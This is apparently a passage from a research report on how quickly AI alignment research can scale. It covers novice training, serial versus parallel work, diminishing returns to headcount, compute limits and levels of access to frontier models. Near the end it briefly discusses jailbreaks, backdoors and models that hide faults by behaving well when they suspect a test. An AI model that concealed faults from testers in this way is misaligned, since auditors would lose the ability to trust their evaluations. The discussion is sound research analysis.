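AI might teach novices faster, or it might do the work that novices now do. The best evidence on both comes from employers, and it suggests a longer route for beginners. In the 2025 interviews, hiring managers said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding agents than junior engineers do, because seniors notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and leave others to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who can judge which research is worth doing and direct AI systems.

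If the employers' predictions are right, AI will take over the experiments that the companies wanted iterators for in 2024. Novices would then lose the job in which they could most easily be useful, and the judgement they would need instead takes longer to learn. John Teichman, who ran the interviews for MATS, says the employers' earlier predictions were right about the direction but liable to change.

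Nobody seems to have tested whether AI tutoring helps researchers become independent sooner. It could plausibly speed up coursework such as ARENA, whose whole curriculum is free online, but that course takes only four or five weeks of a route that lasts well over a year. Kidd argues in a memo that mentors speed people up partly by passing on knowledge that is hard to get any other way, and an AI tutor that learned from published work would have little of that knowledge.

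Selection hasn't become much faster either. MATS used a language model to screen and score applications for summer 2026, but the programme still began more than four months after the deadline. Employers now have to sort through AI-written applications, some from people who cannot discuss the experience on their own résumés.

If AI did cut the novice's lag from 18 months to 12, a hundred novices who started in December 2026 would add 120 researcher-years by December 2029 instead of 90. They would still add none in 2027.

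## Separate work that can be shared from work that must be done in sequence

More researchers help only if there is work for them that isn't waiting for someone else's result. A thousand people can try a thousand jailbreaks on a model in a day, but nobody can check a proof before someone has written it. Adding people can speed up parallel work, which is work they can do side by side, but a programme still takes at least as long as its longest chain of serial steps, which must be done in order. Long before a programme gets down to that minimum, each extra person adds less than the one before, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

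### A programme that takes 25 years with any number of people

In 2022 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a toy model. Suppose that aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that each take at least 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

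The four chunks can run at the same time, so four people could start all of them on the first day. The programme takes 25 years with 184 people or 1,000, and would take as long with a million, although dividing 1,000 researcher-years by the number of people gives 5.4 years for 184 and one year for 1,000.

Soares used the model to argue against researchers who say that their work makes AI more capable but advances alignment even more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the programme would finish with a year to spare. If their work brings AGI two years closer, the four sequential chunks won't be finished in time, even if it also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

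The conclusion holds only if the deadline is close to the length of the chain and the parallel work is easy to staff. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, the chain could not finish anyway. For someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 45 years from now, losing two years lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points. If only 20 people were available for the parallel work, it would take 45 years, and having it done for them would help far more than the two years would. Soares claims that parallel work isn't the bottleneck in the real world, and a toy model can't establish that.

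He expects long chains because of the history of science. He doubts that general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, could have happened without one person spending years reworking the concepts. He also thinks that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas until a generation trained in those ideas learns enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, however large the field becomes, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

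Soares doesn't think all alignment work is serial. Work that mostly involves observing how current systems behave is easy to divide among many people, while work that needs a theory of minds or goals is mostly serial. A good deal of work falls in between. In interpretability, for example, many people could study different parts of a model at once, but only after somebody has found a good way to read its internals.

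Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, had compared safety work with AI development in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). He expected safety research to be "mathier and more insight-based", while people who did not care about safety could cobble together many pieces and rely on computing power. He therefore thought slower economic growth would favour safety, and he wished the deadline were 2055 instead of 2035. In the discussion that followed, he put the odds that his comparison was right at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

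### Researchers who don't stack

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack", meaning that four times as many good ones would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. In his experience, capable newcomers with ideas of their own start a new line of research and do little to speed up anyone else's. But he thought that support staff and one or two like-minded colleagues might double such a researcher's speed.

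Suppose one researcher with a promising idea would need 30 years alone. Doubling that person's speed cuts the time to 15 years. Ten researchers working independently on ten different ideas would still need about 30 years each, not the three they would need if they could split one project evenly. They gain a little from luck, because some ideas turn out to be quicker than others. If each researcher's time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 40 years, the fastest of the ten finishes after about 22 years on average. With a hundred researchers the average is just over 20 years, and adding more can't bring it below 20.

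One former academic who discussed the problem with other alignment researchers wasn't surprised that newcomers pursue their own approaches. He put the odds that two competent researchers on the same topic think alike, and get on well enough to make each other more productive, at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. In a field of 800, each researcher would then have about one to four good partners, most of whom they may never meet. Researchers might combine their efforts better as the field grows, because good matches would be easier to find.

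### The case for more parallel work

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a much more divisible programme in a 2018 interview. He wanted to build and test systems while other people worked out whether the underlying idea was sound. Some questions suited philosophers or computer scientists who had no interest in machine learning, and others called for people who could run large experiments with human participants. He was especially interested in a project at the nonprofit Ought that studied how to break a hard task into pieces so that a hundred people could solve it without any of them understanding the whole. If that works, people could share some of the thinking that seems to need a single mind.

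Christiano also expected alignment to need less new theory than Soares does. He thought it more likely than not that researchers could make systems built with existing machine-learning methods safe. He gave himself a 50% to 60% chance of looking back and finding his view clearly right, and a 10% to 20% chance of finding it clearly wrong. Much of the disagreement about how well alignment work divides therefore comes from disagreement about what the work consists of.

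Kidd's 2023 memo accepts that there may not be enough serial time but draws the opposite practical conclusion. Because existing teams might not finish their sequential work before the deadline, he wanted more teams pursuing different plans that would fail for different reasons. Adding teams raises the chance that at least one plan has a short enough chain of sequential work, or was right in the first place, though it doesn't shorten any one chain. Another participant in the discussion suggested setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and assuming that about 1% would succeed. If their chances were independent, a hundred such teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower if the teams shared mistaken assumptions.

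Other critics deny that alignment is unusual. One pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial kinds of work, while engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime, when governments assign many more people to it. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve, but agreed that a very large number of engineers could help once someone does.

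Two replies to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* question the comparison with AI development. The first is that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that is naturally serial, which is how new areas of mathematics can develop quickly. The second is that semiconductor research, which drives AI progress, is so well funded that it has probably used up its opportunities for parallel work, while safety research has not.

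The semiconductor argument is fairly convincing for a field of about 800 people, where nobody is working on many of the questions. But the comparison matters mainly for the race between alignment and AI development. To convert researcher-years into a date, we only need to know how long alignment's own chain of sequential work is.

### Diminishing returns to headcount

The longest chain of sequential tasks limits a programme's speed only once it has enough people to reach that limit, but diminishing returns begin with the first person added. Economists write research output as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. Charles Jones put the exponent into a model of economic growth in 1995 to allow for researchers who duplicate one another's discoveries. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If λ is 0.5, it multiplies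 output by 1.41, and doubling output takes four times as many researchers.

Estimates of λ vary widely. In 1993, Samuel Kortum reviewed studies of how patents rise with research spending and found values from 0.1 to 0.6. Patents are a poor measure of what researchers discover, and these studies looked at firms and industries, so the low figures may partly reflect how companies use patents. When Jones and three colleagues later studied whether new ideas are becoming harder to find, they used a value of 1 in their main calculations, which assumes no duplication.

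None of this evidence comes from alignment, where the value could be high because many questions are still open, or low because a few research leads choose most of the projects and newcomers crowd into them. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable guess, though not much better than 0.3 or 0.8.

Adding people to a single team can even slow it down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system in the 1960s, observed that adding new people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff stop to train them and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

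### Both limits in the example

The 800 researchers in the example already duplicate some of one another's work, and the estimate of 5,000 researcher-years presumably allows for that. So the exponent should apply only to growth beyond today's size:

effective workforce = N₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^λ

With λ at 0.5, a field that has doubled to 1,600 people works like one of 1,131. Since the headcount grows at the continuous rate r, the effective workforce grows at λr, and the earlier formula for the finishing time becomes

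T = ln(1 + λrW ÷ N₀) ÷ (λr)

In the example, λr is 0.5 × 0.1906, or 0.0953. Multiplying by 5,000 and dividing by 800 gives 0.596. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.467, and dividing that by 0.0953 gives 4.9 years. The finish moves from January 2031 to November 2031. The table shows other values.

| λ | Output when the workforce doubles | Time to reach 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 4.1 years |
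| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4.9 years |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 5.5 years |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 5.9 years |

Even the lowest value of λ adds less than two years, because a field growing 21% a year doesn't grow much beyond its starting size in that time. Uncertainty about λ therefore matters less here than uncertainty about the starting count.

The longest chain in the example takes 3 years whatever λ is. Starting with 800 researchers, the programme takes 4.9 years, so it is still short of people and recruitment helps. If it started with about 2,600, it would finish the 5,000 researcher-years in 3 years, and adding more people would not bring the date forward. Without diminishing returns, about 1,240 would be enough. The earlier figure of 1.4 years for a start of 3,000 people is impossible because the chain still takes 3 years.

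The programme takes 4.9 years only if the chain runs alongside the other work. If the chain has to come first, for example because engineers need a new theory before they can start, only a handful of people are useful for the first 3 years. By December 2029 the field has grown to 1,417 people, equivalent to 1,065 after diminishing returns, and they need another 3.9 years to complete the 5,000 researcher-years. The programme then takes 6.9 years and finishes in late 2033. Starting the other work before the theory is complete could save up to two years, even if researchers have to redo some of it.

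### Finding the longest chain in a real agenda

Engineers plan large projects by looking for the "critical path", which is the same thing as the longest chain. The method carries over to research, though the estimates are rougher:

1. List the results that other results wait for. Leave out anything that would merely be nice to know.
2. For each result, write down which earlier ones it needs, and ask whether a draft of the earlier result would do.
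3. Estimate the shortest time for each, as if staff were unlimited, and add up the time for thinking, training runs, replication and review.
4. Add the times along every route from start to finish. The route with the largest total is the longest chain.

Iterated amplification, Christiano's 2018 plan, is a good agenda to try this on because he described its parts clearly. A person first trains a weak AI system. Once it is good enough, the person uses several copies of it as assistants. This makes the person a more capable supervisor, and together they train a stronger system. Copies of that system then help supervise the next one. The hope is that the supervisors always stay ahead of the system in training and that each system stays aligned.

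The dependencies below follow from Christiano's account. The times are guesses for illustration, in months.

| Result | Waits for | Thinking | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in which people solve hard tasks in pieces | Nothing | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| First model trained with the method | Nothing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Finished argument that teams of aligned assistants stay aligned | Experiments with people | 6 | 0 | 6 |
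| Search for inputs that make the model misbehave | First model | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Three more training rounds | The argument and the search | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Independent replication and review | Training rounds | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The route that begins with the experiments takes 9 + 6 + 9 + 6 = 30 months. The route that begins with the first model takes 27 months. The longest chain therefore takes two and a half years, even though researchers can work on some of the six results in parallel.

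A larger team could run the experiments on more people at once and perhaps save three months. Both routes would then take 27 months, so the programme would have to shorten both to save any more time. Extra staff would not shorten the three training rounds, which must run in order because the model from each round supervises the next. A team could start those rounds before the argument was finished, but it might have to repeat them if the argument exposed a flaw.

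One finished line of research suggests that two and a half years is not unreasonably long. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, showed that they could train simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2019, to summarising text in 2020 and to following general instructions in early 2022. These four steps, each depending on the one before, took nearly five years. The teams were small and were waiting for better language models, so the work might have been possible in less time. A planner could check the guesses in the table against several histories like this one.

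### What faster thinking would shorten

Adding people can't shorten a step that one person has to do, but that person thinking faster can. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, makes this point about economic growth. If each person gets more done, one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, each starting without the others' knowledge. Higher productivity would then help serial projects most. The reply acknowledges that this fails if growth speeds up everything except thinking.

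Some help of that kind is available now. Participants in the discussion of serial work suggested paying people to cook and run errands for the best theorists and to be on call to tutor them in unfamiliar mathematics. A theorist who already spends half of the working week on the hard problem can at most double that time with such help.

AI systems could go further if they did the thinking themselves, and section 9 covers how fast they run. If they did all the thinking in the table ten times faster than people, the route through the experiments would fall from 30 months to 17.4 and the route through the first model from 27 to 17.1, making the agenda only about 1.7 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, both routes would still take 16 months.

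What remains is mostly time in which someone waits for something:

- Training runs take as long as the available computing power dictates.
- Human participants have to sign up, do the tasks and come back for the next round.
- Another team has to repeat the important results, and its training runs take as long as the original ones did.
- The people who will rely on the conclusion have to read the argument and decide whether to believe it.

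The last item may take longer than the table allows, because the table includes no separate time for reviewing the argument. Carlsmith's point that people have to judge conceptual answers by thinking about them also applies to answers from AI. If an AI system wrote the argument in a week and three experts then needed two months to be convinced, the step would take more than two months.

AI could also remove some of the waiting. Ought used people in its experiments partly because the AI systems of 2018 were too weak to do the pieces. Current models could do many of them, which might cut most of the six months of waiting for participants. But the method also depends on human judgment, and experiments on that would still need people.

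If Soares's 25-year chunks consist almost entirely of one mind thinking, they would shrink much more. At ten times human speed, each would take two and a half years, provided that an AI system could do that kind of conceptual work at all. His argument about generations is harder to convert. A newly trained model has no career invested in the old ideas, but it has learned them from the same papers as everyone else, and nobody knows whether it would give them up more easily.

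Estimates that assume a large speed-up often leave out the time needed for work that must be done in sequence. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd roughly calculates how many researchers alignment would need if it were as hard as the Apollo programme, which he puts at 90,000 engineers and scientists for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He assumes that AI makes every safety researcher 30 times as productive and that about three years are available, which gives 9,000 researchers (810,000 / 30 / 3). But Apollo needed nine years even with 90,000 people, so the calculation also requires alignment's sequential work to fit into a third of the time Apollo's took. Much of Apollo's nine years went into building, testing and flying hardware, which faster thinking would have done little to shorten. Alignment doesn't require building rockets, so its sequential work may be easier to speed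 up, but it still includes training runs and reviews that have to wait for one another.

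## Check whether experiment compute limits the pace

Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to train, modify and test models. Much of the waiting in a research programme is for training runs, which take longer when the team has fewer chips. If there isn't enough compute, new researchers spend part of their time queuing, and the programme gains less from adding them than the earlier sections assume. Section 9 covers the compute needed to run AI agents as researchers.

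### What alignment research uses compute for

Theory needs almost none. Someone who writes proofs, or arguments that a system is safe, can work on a laptop.

Experiments on small models need little compute. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers that trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. The study covered 1,601 methods, which comes to about 800 chip-hours of training, or a month on one chip. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, partly to keep each training run under two hours. Its main experiment cost about $18,000, including fees for the AI agents that did the research.

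Results from small models don't always hold for large ones. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was half a point, too small to tell from noise. They suspect they didn't get a good enough signal out of the larger model and that the method could still work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a similar problem in research on making AI more capable, where some algorithm changes help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The methods from Chen and colleagues carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but those were still far smaller than the most capable models available.

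Interpretability research on large models can need a great deal of compute. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its internal activity and train a second network to break that activity into "features", patterns that each stand for something recognisable. Anthropic's interpretability team did this with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and thought finding all the features would take much more compute than training the model had.

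The compute an experiment needs varies most at frontier scale, depending on which stage of training the experiment changes. Chen and colleagues also had an AI agent work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and it tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The tests were quick because the agent could only write new data for the last stage of training. An experiment on an earlier stage might have to repeat part of the main training run. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours, nearly 40,000 times as much as all 1,601 methods together. Repeating even 1% of that run would take about 310,000 chip-hours.

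Alignment experiments may come to need more compute. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably.

### How people and compute combine

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs. With equal weights on people and compute, it is

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where

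- K is experiment compute, as a multiple of its starting level;
- L is research labour, as a multiple of its starting level;
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other.

People usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If salaries rise by 1% relative to the cost of chips, an employer who wants the most research for the money raises compute per researcher by about σ%.

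Suppose a team gets four times as many researchers and no more chips. The gain depends on σ:

- At σ = 1 the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is the square root of K × L. The square root of 4 is 2, so the team does twice as much research.
- At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. Output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × ¼), or 1.6 times the original.
- At σ = 0 the inputs are strict complements, and output equals whichever input is smaller. The extra researchers have nothing to run their experiments on, so output doesn't rise at all.

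Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes, and those with σ below 1 are called complements. If labour and compute are complements, adding labour alone can speed up research only up to a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much research could speed up if labour became unlimited while compute stayed the same. At σ = 0.5, the limit is twice the original speed.

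The gain from adding people also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a Cobb-Douglas function for AI research that puts about two-thirds of the weight on compute. Four times the labour with the same compute then gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times the output, the same as equal weights with an elasticity of 0.5. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a team that spends its money well spends on each input in proportion to its weight. So if a group freely chose to spend 10% of its budget on chips, compute would have a weight of about 10%, and four times the people would give about 3.5 times the output.

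### Estimates for AI research

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity, σ. It uses 27 yearly observations of staff, salaries, computing power and chip prices from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time, and the companies bought so much more compute per employee that salaries became a smaller share of research costs. On this reading σ is 2.58, which makes people and compute good substitutes.

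Their other model measures compute in experiments instead of chips. As companies train larger models, each experiment near the size of the latest model needs more compute, and its price has risen faster than salaries. Salaries still shrank as a share of costs, so companies must have kept buying these experiments as they became more expensive. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are strict complements.

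The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the elasticity wouldn't change, but if it drifted, the elasticity could change a lot. The assumption also means that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, which is the number their second model is supposed to track. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and some of the salaries come from job adverts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only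 10% on final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it, although the two figures may not count the same things.

Forethought doubts that compute limits AI research as much as machinery limits a factory. Economists' estimates for other industries mostly come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Researchers can also design more careful experiments or run smaller ones, which a factory can't do. Forethought adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen without slowing progress in algorithms. That is a good argument against treating compute and researchers as strict complements. Forethought guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0,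 which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Output with 4 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Roughly Whitfill and Wu's model of near-frontier experiments | 1.0 times | 1 time |
| 0.5 | Near the low end of estimates for other industries | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 1.8 times | 5 times |
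| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's guess | 1.9 times | 32 times |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 2.0 times | None |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu's model of total compute | 2.3 times | None |

Except for the case where labour and compute are strict complements, the estimates differ little when labour increases fourfold. They differ widely when it increases a thousandfold, which matters for the later sections on AI labour.

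None of these figures comes from alignment research, and they probably don't carry over as a whole. Most people at the four companies work on making AI more capable, or on products. Small-model work can add many more people before compute limits it, because the chips it needs are cheap and easy to rent. Whitfill and Wu's model of near-frontier experiments seems a better guide to work that has to use the largest models. A single elasticity for the whole field would average over very different projects.

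### What safety researchers get

The best-known promise of compute for alignment is still the 20% that OpenAI offered its Superalignment team in 2023. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got close to that share and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's compute grew at that rate, 20% of its 2023 total would be about 6% of its total after one year and about 2% after two.

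The clearest current figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). One week is a small sample, and "safety work" is probably broader than alignment research as defined here. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together. Nobody seems to have published a comparable share for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a figure that is easy to confuse with the old promise, but that compute is used to monitor OpenAI's models and isn't available for alignment experiments.

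Companies could produce better figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how they distribute compute and that governments collect the figures confidentially. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every job and publish totals by type of work. They also propose rules for which research counts as work on capabilities, since otherwise each company could use its own definition.

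If a company gives alignment research more compute, it has to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when more capable systems arrive, while taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. The baseline case assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and moving more compute from customers to safety research early on lowers that to 51%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but early compute has an advantage because researchers can still build on the results.

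Researchers outside the companies have much less compute. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, lends out a cluster of 256 A100 chips for free, according to the April 2025 version of its *Compute Cluster*. That is plenty for work on small models. In principle, the cluster could do all the training for the 1,601 methods within a day, even though the A100 is older and slower than the H200. But repeating 1% of the Llama run would occupy every chip for more than seven weeks. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a grant programme that includes cloud computing. The US government has been piloting a National AI Research Resource since 2024, but alignment projects have to compete for it with projects from every other field of science.

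Surveys of AI researchers suggest that most don't feel short of compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 of them in 2022, and more named talent than compute as important to a project's success. *Resource Democratization*, a later peer-reviewed analysis with more than 500 responses, found little difference on this between universities and industry. The exception was researchers who already used a lot of compute, who wanted more of it.

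These answers may understate the need. The survey's researchers told AIhub that academics with little compute had already moved into topics that don't require much. Someone who gave up on large models years ago won't report a shortage today. The surveys also cover AI research in general and are several years old. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* pointed out that independent researchers may have no access to chips with enough memory. It also called for a survey of alignment researchers that would include the time they lose moving work between computer systems, but nobody seems to have published one.

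Staff inside a company may see a shortage of researchers rather than compute. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, write that alignment is short of people and that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Their project tried to replace researchers' labour with compute, so they had a reason to see it that way. But a team with access to a large company's chips could easily run out of people first, while an independent researcher runs out of compute.

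### How to tell whether compute is holding a team back

A team can check this with records it mostly already has.

1. Compare how long jobs wait in the queue with how long they run. A ten-hour run that waits two days has a queue problem, although the team may only need to manage its chips better.
2. Ask researchers how many hours last month they had nothing useful to do because a result wasn't ready. People fill such gaps with reading and less important work, so the answer will be too low.
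3. List the projects that the team dropped or shrank for lack of compute, with the size it wanted and the size it ran. Include ideas that nobody proposed because they were obviously unaffordable.
4. Look at how busy the chips are. If many sit unused overnight, compute probably isn't the limit.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest the more direct method of asking research managers how much more they would get done with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers give a rough elasticity. Suppose doubling both would double output. If doubling either alone would raise output 1.4 times, the two gains multiply to about 2, which fits a Cobb-Douglas function. If doubling either alone would raise output only 1.33 times, the gains multiply to about 1.8, less than the joint gain, and the elasticity is about 0.5. If doubling either alone would add nothing, staff and compute are strict complements.

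Managers could easily guess wrong, especially about changes they have never seen. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they produce. Grant-makers could do this for alignment at little extra cost whenever they don't have enough chips for every good applicant. They would still need a way to judge the research, and the results would probably come too late for a programme that starts now.

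### The example with a compute limit

With diminishing returns to headcount, the invented programme of 5,000 researcher-years took 4.9 years. The table shows how long it takes with a compute limit if the 800 researchers start with just enough compute to keep them busy, people and compute have equal weights, and all the work needs compute.

| How people and compute combine | Compute stays the same | Compute halves at the start | Compute doubles every year |
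|---|---|---|---|
| Compute never limits the work | 4.9 years | 4.9 years | 4.9 years |
| Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | 5.5 years | 7.4 years | 3.2 years |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 5.5 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Strict complements | 6.3 years | 12.5 years | 4.9 years |

If compute stays the same, the programme finishes between seven months and a year and a half later. The delay is modest because the workforce doesn't grow very much in five years, so the elasticity has little effect. If researchers and compute are strict complements, the programme takes the same 6.25 years as in the simple division, because new researchers have no compute to work with. In the middle case, with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of recruitment could make the field work faster than 1,600 researchers do with today's compute. At that rate, 5,000 researcher-years of work would take 3.1 years, slightly longer than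 the longest chain.

Halving compute does much more harm, adding two and a half years in the Cobb-Douglas case and more than seven with strict complements. Fortune's account of the Superalignment team suggests that losing compute is a realistic risk for researchers inside a company.

Which column applies depends on where people work and what they study. The first column fits an outside group that shares a fixed cluster. A company team that keeps a constant share of compute while the company's total triples each year gets more than the last column assumes. But if its experiments have to use models close to the frontier, and those models grow as fast as the company's compute, the team can't run more experiments than before, so the first column applies.

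A compute shortage can also lengthen the longest chain. In the iterated amplification agenda from section 4, three training rounds include about six months of waiting. If twice the chips halved that wait, the longest chain would fall from 30 months to 27. Spreading the extra chips over parallel projects would leave it at 30, so a programme with a near deadline should give its training rounds priority for compute.

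## Check whether access to frontier models limits the pace

A researcher with plenty of chips may still be unable to study the models that matter most, because the leading companies don't let outsiders download their best ones. Only about one in seven of the people McAleese counted work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Most of the others use those companies' models as ordinary customers, or study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

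### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, people can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and the freedom to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). Outside-the-box access covers how the company built the model, including its code, training data and internal test results. The paper is about auditors, but alignment researchers use many of the same techniques.

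| Access | Alignment research it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or API (a channel for sending a model requests from a program) | Tests of behaviour, manual jailbreaks | Finding out what inside the model caused a behaviour |
| API that also gives probabilities | Faster automated searches for jailbreaks | Most interpretability |
| Fine-tuning | Building model organisms, training away faults, looking for hidden abilities | Interpretability, unless the company also shares activations |
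| Activations | Interpretability, stronger attacks | Tracing a fault to its origin in training |
| Full weights | All of the above, without asking permission for each experiment | Tracing a fault to its origin in training |
| Training data and logs | Finding which data or training stage produced a fault | Experiments on the model, unless the researcher also has one of the other kinds of access |

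Casper and colleagues argue that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so black-box testers mostly find the failures they thought to look for. These testers can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any model, record how the system actually behaves, and carry less risk than tests that need stronger forms of access. They are enough for studying sycophancy, which shows up in ordinary conversation, but much less useful for studying models that hide their faults, because such a model could behave well whenever it suspects a test.

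Outsiders can do deeper work without holding the weights. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager argued in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) for letting researchers work through interfaces that the company controls. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites both their paper and Casper and colleagues' for the claim that existing APIs lack the depth and flexibility that much research needs. For example, researchers may want the base model, the version from before the training that turns it into an assistant. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that a company can offer this through an API. It also calls for companies to keep older models available, because researchers still learn from them after newer ones come out. If a company withdraws a model halfway through a project, the team may have to start again.

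### How far behind the open-weight models are

Outsiders can get the full weights of open-weight models, but these models are less capable than the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had been four months behind on average since January on its index of general capability. An earlier estimate of its was three months.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that one open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on a different general index only 3.4 months after a closed model first reached that score, though by then the best closed model scored 60. The forum post *how far behind are open models* argues that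 public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post acknowledges that its data are imperfect and that some outside providers may run the open models badly, which would make the gap look larger.

All these estimates compare open models with publicly known closed models, but company staff can study newer ones. Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October, and had released none of them by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The July model adds at least three months to the estimated lag, which puts outsiders about seven months behind Anthropic's own staff, or about eleven if the forum post is right.

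A lag of this length does little harm to much alignment research. For example, someone looking for a better way to remove sycophancy can use a model from last spring. The lag matters when a fault first appears in the newest models, or when researchers need to show that a method still works on them.

### Who has deeper access in 2026

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of proprietary models had only black-box access and limited documents. A few outsiders now have much more.

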